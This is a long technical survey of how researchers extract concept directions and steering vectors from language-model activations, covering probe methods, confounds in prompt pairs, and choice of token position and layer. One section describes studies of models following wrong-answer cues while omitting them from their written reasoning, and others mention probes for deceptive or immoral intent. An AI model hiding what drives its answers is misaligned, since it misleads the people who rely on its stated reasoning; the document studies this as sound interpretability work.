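| Method | Question answering | Transfer to general responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recursive feature machine | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Linear regression | 92.0% | 78.6% |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 71.0% |
| LAT (PCA) | 77.3% | 80.1% |

Logistic regression was the best of these methods on the original task and the worst after transfer, below even LAT. But accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the direction, so a badly placed threshold could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

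Combining layers helped more consistently than nonlinearity did. Beaglehole and colleagues projected each layer's activations onto that layer's direction and trained a second predictor on the projections. With linear regression at both stages, transfer accuracy rose from 78.6% to 84.0%. Using the recursive feature machine for the first stage raised it only slightly more, to 84.6%. The best detector on each hallucination dataset used the nonlinear method somewhere, but so did four of the eight regression-based variants they tried. Picking the winner by test score also favours the method with more entries.

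### Good detectors can point in different directions

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied prompts in which the system's instruction (usually written by a developer) contradicts the user's. For example, one might require JSON and the other plain prose. They used 41 conflicts and labelled each example by which instruction the model followed. They applied difference in means, LDA and logistic regression to activations at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. Their comparison includes LDA instead of PCA.

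In Llama-3.1-8B, the best balanced accuracy at any layer was 0.81 for the difference in means, 0.97 for LDA and 0.92 for logistic regression. The directions themselves were very different:

| Pair of directions | Mean absolute cosine across layers | Corresponding angle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means and LDA | 0.022 | 89° |
| Difference in means and logistic regression | 0.069 | 86° |
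| LDA and logistic regression | 0.296 | 73° |

Two random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions would have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the first pair is nearly as unrelated as a random pair. The cosines for the same pairs were similar in Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, at 0.03–0.05, 0.05–0.11 and 0.33–0.37.

The difference in means is a weak classifier here, although Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the three probes as equivalent. They also trained a baseline classifier without activations, using only which instructions conflicted, how the prompts were phrased and which side gave which instruction. Its accuracy was 0.80, so the difference in means may reflect little more than which conflicts the model tends to resolve in the system's favour. In the other two models, the difference in means did no better than this baseline. Accuracy fell to about 0.5 with shuffled labels,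 so that control alone would not have revealed the problem. The comparison between LDA and logistic regression is stronger evidence, because both clearly beat the baseline and their directions are about 73 degrees apart.

This can happen even in a very simple case. Suppose both classes are Gaussian, with a variance of one in every direction, and their means are 6 apart. A direction at an angle $\theta$ to $\delta$ then has

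$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{6\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Along $\delta$ the AUC is above 0.9999. At 48 degrees from $\delta$ it is still 0.998, the average that logistic regression reached in Henry's comparison. Two directions that are 48 degrees from $\delta$ on opposite sides are 96 degrees apart, so they are slightly more than perpendicular and yet equally good detectors. The better the classes separate, the wider the range of directions that work.

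A high AUC on held-out data is good evidence that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two classes, but weak evidence that a particular vector is the model's own direction for the concept, because a very different vector might have scored just as well.

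## How the choice of prompts defines the direction

All three methods compute a vector from two groups of activations, so the result depends on how the two groups of prompts differ, whatever the researcher calls that difference. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from the text encoder of an image generator. When the pairs for an "age" direction contrasted young women with old men, the resulting vector changed people's gender as well as their age. Age and gender always changed together in those pairs, so a different method wouldn't have separated them, and the split-half check wouldn't have detected the problem.

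Prompt pairs for language models often differ in more than the intended concept. In one formality pair from *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), the first prompt asks for a professional email summarising quarterly performance, and the second asks for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. These prompts also differ in medium and recipient. If every pair looked like this, the direction could just as well represent "work" or "email" as formality. It would be safer to ask for two emails to the same person and change only the tone.

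### Task templates and stimulus sets

Zou and colleagues use a template for concepts that asks the model to consider the amount of a concept in a text, gives the text, and ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of <concept> is". They tested it on utility, meaning how desirable a situation is, using LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and pairs of short scenarios, one better than the other. Accuracy fell greatly when they gave the model the same scenarios without the template. This fits the earlier suggestion that the template helps PCA by making the concept a large source of variation. The difference in means would probably lose less accuracy without the template, because it uses the labels to find the average contrast even when that contrast is small.

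The template also determines which version of a concept the direction captures. Zou and colleagues could use the concept template to track whether the model judged a described action to be immoral. To track whether the model itself was inclined to act immorally, they got better results from pairs in which opposed instructions made the model behave in opposite ways. Even then, the resulting detector also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless answers. They think the phrase's strong association with immoral acts may be responsible, and they warn that the detector may not reliably track intent.

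Changing the texts inside the template mattered much less. Zou and colleagues extracted a truthfulness direction from three small sets of questions and answers, then used it to choose answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. These are the accuracies for three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat:

| Texts used to find the direction | 7B | 13B | 70B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
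| 50 examples from ARC-Challenge, another question-answering benchmark | 55.0% | 49.6% | 65.9% | 56.8% |
| 5 examples that the 13B model wrote | 58.9% | 53.1% | 69.8% | 60.6% |
| 6 sample questions from TruthfulQA's own prompt, with false answers from the 13B model | 58.2% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 60.7% |

Picking the answer that the model rated most probable scored only 32.3% on average. Zou and colleagues take the similar scores as evidence that the models have one consistent internal concept of truthfulness. But very different directions can score equally well, as the previous section showed, so the cosines between the three vectors would be a better test. All three sets also used the same question about truthfulness, so the similar scores may come from the shared template and don't show that the choice of prompts is unimportant.

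*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared difference-in-means vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat, built from the same multiple-choice questions using seven types of prompt. The types varied in whether the text already ended with the answer, whether it began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples. The cossimilarities between vectors from different types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because new samples of 200 or more questions gave nearly the same vector for any one type, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

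Yet all seven types steered about equally well on average. One explanation is that each vector combines a behaviour component, which all seven share, with a larger component specific to its format. If the format-specific components are unrelated and the vectors are equally long, a cosine of 0.07 means that the shared component has about a quarter of each vector's length ($\sqrt{0.07} \approx 0.26$). That might be enough for steering, but most of each vector would have nothing to do with the behaviour.

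### Why negation breaks truth directions

A direction for truth should work on both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Marks and Tegmark report that Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested truth classifiers by Azaria and Mitchell and found that they failed on statements containing "not".

This can happen when another feature correlates with truth in ordinary statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as such a feature. Beijing and China are closely associated both in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false.

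Let $t$ be the average change in the activation due to truth, and $a$ the average change due to close association. The differences in means for affirmative and negated statements are then

$$\delta_{\text{aff}} = t + a, \qquad \delta_{\text{neg}} = t - a,$$

and their dot product is

$$\delta_{\text{aff}}^\top\delta_{\text{neg}} = |t|^2 - |a|^2.$$

This product is also the average score of true negated statements along $\delta_{\text{aff}}$ minus the average score of false ones. If association affects the activation more than truth does, the product is negative, and $\delta_{\text{aff}}$ scores false negated statements higher than true ones on average. If the two effects are equally large, the two directions are perpendicular.

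Marks and Tegmark saw all of these cases in LLaMA-2-13B. In the early layers, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations separated along the opposite direction. The two directions were perpendicular further up and aligned in later layers, as $t$ grew relative to $a$. Model size seems to have a similar effect. Statements that one number is larger than another and statements that one is smaller separated along opposite directions in the 13B model, but along a common direction in the 70B model. In the 7B model, the statements grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

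The algebra also suggests a remedy, which is to train on statements together with their opposites. If a fraction $q$ of the statements are affirmative, and half of each kind are true, the difference in means is

$$q(t + a) + (1-q)(t - a) = t + (2q - 1)\,a.$$

With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the association $a$ cancels and only $t$ remains. With three affirmative statements for every negated one, half of $a$ remains as well.

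Marks and Tegmark found that training probes on statements and their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets. When they added negated statements to the city statements, accuracy improved mostly on other negated statements, which were about what Spanish words don't mean. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although the test sets had little in common with either. In the two larger models, every type of probe trained on both kinds of comparison classified statements about Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy.

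This remedy removes only features whose correlation with truth reverses in the opposite statements. The model might also represent whether people commonly believe a statement. People believe that Paris is in France and that it is not in Japan, so this feature would correlate with truth in both kinds of statement and remain in $t$. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from common belief.

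Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failures on negation come from the language models, not the probes. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, the type of probe made hardly any difference.

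"Success" here means only an AUC above 0.5, which shows, roughly speaking, that truth outweighs association, but not that the detector is good. The result is also consistent with the training data being at fault. A more capable model has a larger $t$ relative to $a$, so a direction from affirmative statements alone may carry over to negated ones. Adding the opposites to the training data removes $a$ and should help in weaker models too.

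Negation can also introduce a confound. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, mention that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found truth and polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) in distinct subspaces of the activations. Polarity therefore has its own effect on the activations, and if "not" always appears on the same side of the contrast, the extracted direction will also include that effect.

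Sadiekh and colleagues studied pairs of harmful and safe claims. In some pairs, the safe claim negated the harmful one by adding "not" and kept the other words the same. In others, the safe claim was written independently on the same topic, so no fixed word marked it as safe, but many other things could vary. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The altered sentence no longer denied anything, so a direction that reflects meaning should have trouble distinguishing it from the harmful claim.

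They ran this control with contrast-consistent search, the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues. Scores dropped only in the models that had consistently distinguished harmful from safe claims. The control takes little effort and could be used with any method that relies on negated pairs.

### Truth and likely text

True statements are usually more probable as text than false ones. Truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement for the city statements, and at 0.95 for the Spanish words. A direction extracted from either dataset might therefore represent how probable a text is.

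The negated statements also help separate truth from probability, because the two are negatively correlated in these statements (−0.63 and −0.89). After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. A detector based only on probability would classify these statements backwards.

Marks and Tegmark also built a dataset for probability alone. It has 10,000 pieces of non-factual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one, according to LLaMA-13B. Probes trained to tell these apart did well on the Spanish words, as the correlation of 0.95 would suggest. On datasets where truth and probability run in opposite directions, they did worse than chance. A probe that classifies both affirmative and negated statements correctly must therefore be using something besides probability.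 (The direction from likely text still turned out to be surprisingly good for steering, which a later section takes up.)

As a different control, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the same classifiers on its activations. The classifiers' AUCs for true and false statements about animals were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The classifiers therefore can't produce a truth direction from arbitrary activations. But a random network also hasn't learned which words tend to occur together, so this control can't show whether the trained model's direction represents truth, word association or probability.

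### Answer letters and variation between inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that balancing the answer letters in multiple-choice pairs, as researchers usually do, isn't enough to cancel the letters' effect. In 40 datasets about models' behaviour and personality, they randomised whether A or B showed the behaviour. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", they randomised those as well.

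To measure how well a vector worked on a question, they added it at multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and, each time, subtracted the other answer's logit from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The steerability is the slope of a line fitted to these differences, and a negative slope means that the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour.

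The slopes depended on the letter of the intended answer, even though the training pairs were balanced. On questions about corrigibility, the vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B. On questions about whether the model knows it is a language model, it worked better when the intended answer was A. Vectors also generally worked better when the intended answer was "Yes".

Suppose that a vector raises the preference for the behaviour by $b$, and the preference for answer A over B by $g$. The total effect is $b + g$ on questions where A shows the behaviour and $b - g$ on questions where B does. With equal numbers of both kinds, the average effect is $b$. If $b$ is positive but smaller than $g$, the vector raises the preference for the behaviour on average but lowers it on half of the questions.

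Tan and colleagues' results partly fit this picture. In datasets with low average steerability, the slopes often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero, and in several datasets steering moved almost half of the questions the wrong way. The letters and the yes-or-no wording explained much of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others. Balanced pairs don't guarantee that $g$ is zero, because the later layers can still turn the vector into a preference for one letter.

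Results vary just as much between datasets. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the share of questions that moved the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50% across 36 datasets. Tan and colleagues found that datasets that steered well in Llama 2 7B Chat also tended to steer well in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, so the behaviour and the prompts seem to matter more than the model. A later section covers which geometric properties of the pairs predict how well a dataset steers.

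Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors after adding instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually worked on the new ones too, though less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both sets of prompts, which is a problem for steering a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

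### Absent concepts and opposite concepts

The direction depends on whether the negative text in each pair expresses the opposite of the concept or just lacks it. For honesty, the negative text could be a lie, or it could be a recipe, where honesty doesn't come up.

Take passages that are morally good, morally bad or morally neutral. Suppose that moral content of any kind shifts the activation by $m$, and that goodness and badness shift it by $v$ and $-v$. Relative to neutral passages, good ones then lie at $m + v$ and bad ones at $m - v$. The possible contrasts are:

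| Contrast | Difference in means |
| --- | --- |
| Good passages minus bad passages | $2v$ |
| Good passages minus neutral passages | $m + v$ |
| Equal numbers of good and bad passages minus neutral passages | $m$ |

If the positive prompts are morally good passages and the negative prompts are morally bad ones, the moral content they share cancels completely. The resulting direction is useless for detecting whether a text has moral content, because neutral passages would score halfway between the good and bad ones. Contrasting good passages with bad ones is the right choice for finding a direction from bad to good. Using only good passages as positives and neutral ones as negatives gives a direction that mixes moral content with goodness.

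Henry meant his negative prompts to lack the concept. He had language models write the pairs and kept only those whose labels several models agreed on. In a companion study, 31 people gave 540 usable ratings to 180 of these pairs. For 14 of the 17 concepts, the raters considered the negatives valid at least 76% of the time. The figure was about 63% for causation and deception, and 45% for moral valence. No two raters agreed that any of the ten moral-valence pairs they rated was valid. For all three concepts, the negatives tended to express the opposite of the concept.

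These pairs separated as cleanly as the others. No measure of separation can be used to detect the problem, because a classifier easily distinguishes opposites. Agreement between several language models was not enough to detect it either, so someone has to read the pairs to find it.

### Transfer to other forms, tasks and cues

A direction that represents the named concept should also work on prompts that express the concept in other ways. Bao and colleagues trained truth classifiers for Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or", where all of them beat chance. On three of the topics they did better with "and" than with "or", which may mean that the model has more trouble judging whether "or" statements are true. The classifiers also generalized to question answering, including multiple-choice questions from MMLU,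 a broad benchmark of academic subjects. A question with an answer has a quite different form from a statement, so this is good evidence that the direction doesn't depend on sentence structure.

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for steering. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. Models often follow such cues without mentioning them in their written reasoning. The researchers built a vector from the difference between reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that didn't.

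A vector built from pairs with the professor might just make the model talk about professors. To rule this out, Nguyen and colleagues built vectors from four kinds of cue, including the professor, a block of metadata and a tip from an insider, and tested each vector on all four. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors from a different cue worked about as well as vectors from the same cue. The choice of test questions mattered much more. Vectors matched to the test questions raised the share of answers that mentioned the professor by 26 percentage points on MMLU, but by only 6 points on GPQA, a harder science benchmark.

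Four methods of constructing the vector gave similar gains on MMLU, from 24 to 28 points. One used text from a fixed template instead of the model's own reasoning. Another optimised the vector directly so that the model would say it should consider the hints in the problem, without naming a particular cue.

Another possible confound is that the vector makes the cue more prominent, so that the model both follows it and mentions it more often. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this. On MMLU, the share of answers that matched the cue barely changed (32% before steering and 35% after), while the share of those answers that didn't mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%. The vector seems to affect whether the model reports the cue, as they intended. However, steering worked reliably only in the largest of their three models, so most of the evidence for broad transfer comes from that model.

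### Automatic construction of prompts

Researchers increasingly have language models write the pairs. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process for vectors that steer a model from one word to a related one, for example from "treasury" to "bank". In each prompt, the model guesses a word from a list of clues that doesn't include it. The two lists in a pair share clues that fit both words, such as "money" and "finance", so the topic stays fixed. The positive list adds clues for "bank", such as "teller", and the negative list adds clues for "treasury", such as "bonds".

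GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters then reduced these to about 130:

1. A set of fixed rules removed lists that contained the answer or a near-synonym, very general clues such as "thing", and pairs whose lengths differed by more than two tokens.
2. GPT-4o checked, among other things, that the shared clues really fit both words.
3. A logistic-regression probe tested whether the model's activations distinguished the two lists, and pairs with an AUC below 0.70 were out.
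4. A final step merged near-duplicates.

So three quarters of the pairs failed the filters, even though a strong model wrote them from detailed instructions. Another model judged the resulting vectors in Llama-3.1-8B on a scale up to 2. They scored 0.66 on sentences that normally lead to the original word, 0.18 on unrelated sentences, and 1.28 on sentences that already suggest the new word. On that last group, a vector made by subtracting the words' input embeddings scored 0.43. This baseline doesn't use prompts, so the comparison supports the approach as a whole but doesn't show how much the filters contributed.

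The third filter removes pairs that contain no contrast the model can represent, but Henry's opposites would easily pass it. It could also make a confound worse, because pairs with an obvious accidental difference are the easiest to separate.

Using language models to write the pairs can also give all the pairs the same writing habits. Fourteen models wrote Henry's pairs, and he points out that the pairs might reflect how such models tend to write about a contrast. He proposes repeating the analysis with pairs written by people, but has not done so.

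One can also start from a vector and search for a prompt that reproduces its effect. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) built a vector for answering in German from German and English versions of the same questions and answers. Akar then searched automatically for a string of tokens that, when added to a prompt, produced nearly the same activations as adding the vector. The string made the model answer in German almost as reliably as the vector did, and it worked on other prompts and in other models.

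The search doesn't reveal what the vector represents, because it usually produces unreadable text. In Akar's pairs, the question and answer were either both in German or both in English, so the contrast was between German and English conversations. A vector for "this conversation is in German" would also make a model answer in German. Pairs that kept the question in English and changed only the language of the answer would come closer to the intended concept.

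### Checks for someone building pairs

Most of the problems above are cheap to find before anyone relies on the direction.

1. Decide whether the negatives should lack the concept or express its opposite, and have at least two people read a sample of the pairs with that question in mind. Ten pairs were enough to expose the problem with moral valence.

2. Try to predict the labels from surface features alone, such as length, the last word, the presence of "not", and the probability of the text. If a simple classifier does better than chance, the direction will probably contain those features too.

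3. Include pairs in which the likely confounds are reversed, and look at the results for each kind separately. An average over A and B answers, or over affirmative and negated statements, can hide a direction that fails on half of them.

4. Keep the name of the behaviour out of the prompts. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) requires prompts that give a behaviour an occasion to appear without naming it. A prompt for refusal, for instance, should make refusing a real option. If only the positive prompts contain the word "refuse", the direction may partly represent that word.

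5. Write a second set of pairs in a different format, ideally with a different author, and compute the cosine between the two directions. The split-half agreement within each set shows how high this cosine could be, given the noise. If it is much lower, a large part of at least one direction comes from the format or the author's habits.

6. Test the direction on new topics and genres. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* sets aside 50 prompts for this purpose, which its authors never use to compute the vector.

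7. Recompute the paired differences from the stored prompts and compare their average with the saved vector, as *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* recommends. The cosine should be close to 1, and keeping its sign will catch a vector that someone saved backwards. This won't catch labels that were wrong from the start, which is another reason to read the pairs.

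## Where to read: token position and layer

A set of contrast pairs gives a separate difference-in-means vector at every layer and token position, and these vectors can differ greatly. Even with the same prompts and method, computing the vector at a different token can give one that hardly works instead of one that steers well.

### What one activation contains

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an activation depends only on the text up to its position. The statements "Madrid is the capital of Spain." and "Madrid is the capital of Norway." therefore have identical activations at every layer up to and including the word "of", and the paired difference there is zero. At the country name the difference is large, but it reflects everything that distinguishes "Spain" from "Norway", including climate and spelling. The full stop is the same token in both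 statements, so any difference there must have come through attention.

Training also shapes what each position holds. The model learns to predict the next token at every position, so each activation has to support that prediction. It can also hold information that later positions use through attention. For example, a full stop has little meaning of its own, but the activation at that position can hold a summary of the sentence before it.

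### The usual choices

For a concept tied to a particular word, one can read the activations at that word. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) mentions the last token of an entity's name and the tokens that state an answer as common choices. However, the resulting direction may capture the word instead of the concept. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word of each statement, the leading principal components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so those ending in "China" sat together whether they were true or false. Balancing the words across true and false statements removes this effect from the difference in means but not from PCA, as with the answer letters A and B.

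LAT and many other studies, including Henry's, read activations at the final token of the prompt by default. The model also predicts the first word of its reply at this position, so a refusal direction extracted there may partly represent starting with "Sorry" instead of "Sure".

With multiple-choice pairs, researchers often record activations at the answer letter. Braun, for example, records them at the letter A or B in layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. The next token is probably a closing bracket after either letter, so the model doesn't need to represent the behaviour to predict it. If the activations represent the behaviour anyway, the model has computed what the answer means, presumably for use in later text.

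Chat models also let researchers read activations at the tokens that the chat template wraps around each message to mark where it ends and who speaks next. These tokens are the same in every prompt, so their identity can't become a nuisance feature. But their number varies between models, as Akar points out, and a position that works in one model may have no counterpart in another.

Averaging over tokens avoids having to pick one. If all texts have $T$ tokens and $\delta_t$ is the difference in means at position $t$, the averaged activations give

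$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t.$$

If only 5 of 100 tokens carry the concept, and its direction is the same at each, $\bar\delta$ is a twentieth as long as the difference at any one of those tokens. Variation in topic affects nearly every token, so it shrinks much less. Averaging therefore suits properties that run through a whole text. *EPSVEC* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to capture how real documents differ from a model's imitations of them. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that vectors for different languages worked better when averaged over tokens than when taken from the last token, possibly because the last token is often punctuation, which may carry little information about the language.

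### Locating information with activation patching

Instead of guessing which positions matter, one can test them with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark used it to look for truth. Their prompt has two statements labelled TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second version replaces "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the last statement true. The experiment then has four steps:

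1. Run the model on the true version and store the activation at every layer and position.
2. Run it on the false version, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the stored one. Everything computed later then depends on the replacement.
3. Record the log probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" as the next token.
4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

In LLaMA-2-13B, replacing activations mattered in three places. Two of these were the city's name and the end of the prompt. At the city's name, the patch in effect turns Chicago into Toronto before the model has used the name. At the end of the prompt, converting the activations directly into token scores gives high scores to words such as "true" and "True", so the model has already reached its answer.

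The third place was the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Both prompts have the same tokens at these positions, so the activations there differ only in what the model has computed from the earlier text. Marks and Tegmark hypothesize that these activations store whether the statement is true. They took their truth directions from the deepest of these activations, at the full stop in layer 15.

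Patching shows where the model holds information that affects its answer, but not what that information is. Toronto is closely associated with Canada, so these activations might encode that association rather than whether the statement is true. The patch also replaces the whole activation, so it doesn't single out a direction.

In the 7B and 13B models, information gathered at the full stop both for cities and for the meanings of Spanish words, but in the 70B model this happened only for cities. A position that patching finds in a small model therefore needs to be checked again in a larger one.

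### How much the template token matters

In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) measured how token choice affects steering in Llama-3.1-8B. They used 512 concepts in five classes: fears, love of a particular place, personas, academic experts and moods. For each concept, they took 400 general statements and put an instruction in front of half of them, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". They then used a recursive feature machine, the nonlinear method described earlier, to find a direction separating the prompts with the instruction from those without it.

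They kept the prompts and the method fixed and varied only the token they read from. The four candidates were the tokens Llama's template places just before the reply: a marker that opens the speaker's label, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the label, and a line break. The table gives the share of concepts successfully steered for each token.

| Token | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
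| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

Moving the reading position two tokens later, from the opening marker to the closing marker, raised success from 72.5% to 99.0% for moods but lowered it from 74.5% to 10.3% for fears. The trend was similar for the difference in means, PCA, and linear and logistic regression, so the choice of method doesn't explain it.

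The template fixes the next token at the first three positions, so the model can predict it without the concept. The positions presumably differ because attention has gathered different information at each one for later use, which suggests using attention to choose between them.

At each layer, attention gives every token a set of weights over itself and the earlier tokens. The weights add up to one and determine how much information it takes from each of them. Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the template token that puts the most weight on the instruction:

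$$t_\ell = \arg\max_{t}\; \max_{p} \sum_{j} A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p).$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$ at layer $\ell$ in prompt $p$, and the sum runs over the tokens of the instruction. The choice of token can differ from layer to layer, so with 32 layers and four tokens there are $4^{32}$ combinations, too many to test by steering.

This raised average success to 78.2%, from 49.3% for the closing marker, which Beaglehole and colleagues had used for every concept. Much of the gain comes from avoiding a bad token, since the opening marker alone averages 61.3% and the best single token for each class averages 73.5%. Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the experts, where using different tokens at different layers helped a lot. But finding the best token for each class takes a full round of steering tests, while the attention weights require only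 running the model on the training prompts.

Choosing the token whose activation changed most when the instruction was added worked less well. Davarmanesh and colleagues suggest that some of that change is unrelated to the concept. For example, adding an instruction shifts the position of every later token, which alone changes its activation. They also used the attention weights as training labels, so that prompts in which the instruction had little influence counted for less, which raised the success rate above 90%. Both steps need pairs in which a known stretch of text introduces the concept, so they would not work for true and false statements.

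### When the position hardly matters

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found much smaller differences between template tokens. They had models choose between two tasks at a time and used the choices to estimate how strongly each model preferred each of 6,000 tasks. They trained linear probes to predict these estimates from the activations.

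In Gemma-3-27B, activations at the token that closes the user's turn, the token that names the assistant's role, and the last token before the reply predicted scores on held-out tasks about equally well. At each position's best layer, the correlations between predicted and actual scores were within 0.01 of each other. Averaging over the words of the task gave clearly worse predictions. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the role token and the last token before the reply were slightly better than the token that closes the user's turn.

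Gilg and colleagues also say that probes from different token positions point in essentially the same direction, but the cosines they show compare different layers at the same position. A cosine between probes from two positions at the same layer would settle the question. The similar correlations don't, because probes with equal accuracy can be nearly perpendicular, as the comparison of detectors showed.

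The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because this comparison was about reading and the one by Davarmanesh and colleagues was about steering. Several neighbouring tokens may hold the same readable information even though vectors extracted from them affect the output differently.

### Predicting good positions without labels

A long piece of reasoning can contain thousands of tokens, and training a probe at each candidate position would require labels for all of them. In November 2026, Dimofte and colleagues proposed a score that predicts, without any labels, where a probe will work.

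Their score builds on the logit lens, which applies a model's final step, the conversion into token probabilities, to an activation from an earlier layer. This often gives nonsense in early layers, because the activation isn't yet in the form that the final step expects. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix $\bar J_\ell$, which estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ changes the final layer, averaged over many texts. Leaving out a normalisation step, the resulting probabilities are

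$$P_\ell(h) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \bar J_\ell h),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores. One then lists the tokens related to the concept, such as "left" and "up" for direction of movement. Dimofte and colleagues define the loudness of the concept as the logarithm of the total probability of these tokens. It is high where the model is close to putting the concept into words.

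They tested the score on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B navigating small mazes. To label a position, they cut off the reasoning there and made the model name its next move. A linear probe then predicted this move from the activation; chance accuracy was 25%. For GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on random positions reached 75.1% at the 20 loudest positions in each reasoning trace and 65.5% at random ones. For Qwen, the figures were 43.2% at the 60 loudest positions and 34.7% at random ones.

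Loud positions are often direction words, where prediction is easy, but accuracy rose with loudness even when these words and the two tokens on either side were excluded. The loudness of words about the maze's layout didn't predict accuracy, so the score doesn't just measure how informative a position is in general. The results also held when the label came from the maze itself (whether the goal lay to the left or the right).

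The method also did better than the full-stop rule. With one position per sentence in GPT-OSS-20B, the probe trained on random positions scored 57.0% at the loudest token and 51.8% at the final punctuation. But a probe trained on the punctuation scored 58.0% there, so the punctuation did hold the information, in a form the first probe couldn't read as well.

Choosing a layer by loudness was not clearly better than using the middle layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, this method selected layer 15, where the probe scored 80.0%, compared with 81.8% at the best layer, 17. Token position mattered more, with loud positions beating random ones by 12 to 16 percentage points at every layer.

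So far the evidence covers one kind of task and one concept, direction. A second test, on the maze's layout, was inconclusive because the probes could hardly decode the layout anywhere. Direction also has obvious words associated with it. Deception would be a harder case, since a model may deceive someone without being close to saying so. The experiments didn't test steering, so loud positions may not be the best source of steering vectors.

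### Where to add the vector

The tokens that receive a steering vector need not be the ones that supplied it. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four choices, using the difference in means each time. Both the strength of the steering and the point at which the output became unstable depended on the choice. These are the largest multipliers in the experiments:

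| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma | LLaMA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

The numbers are the limits of the ranges tested, so they show only roughly how much steering each setup tolerates. But they differ by a factor of up to 27, so a multiplier from one setup doesn't indicate what multiplier to use in another. A comparison of two extraction methods could also be misleading if the researchers added the vectors at different positions.

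### Sweeping over layers

A transformer layer also offers several places to record an activation. Im and Li compared four of them in Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers:

1. the output of the attention part, before the model adds it to the residual stream
2. the residual stream after this addition
3. the output of the feedforward part, before the model adds it
4. the residual stream after the second addition, at the end of the layer.

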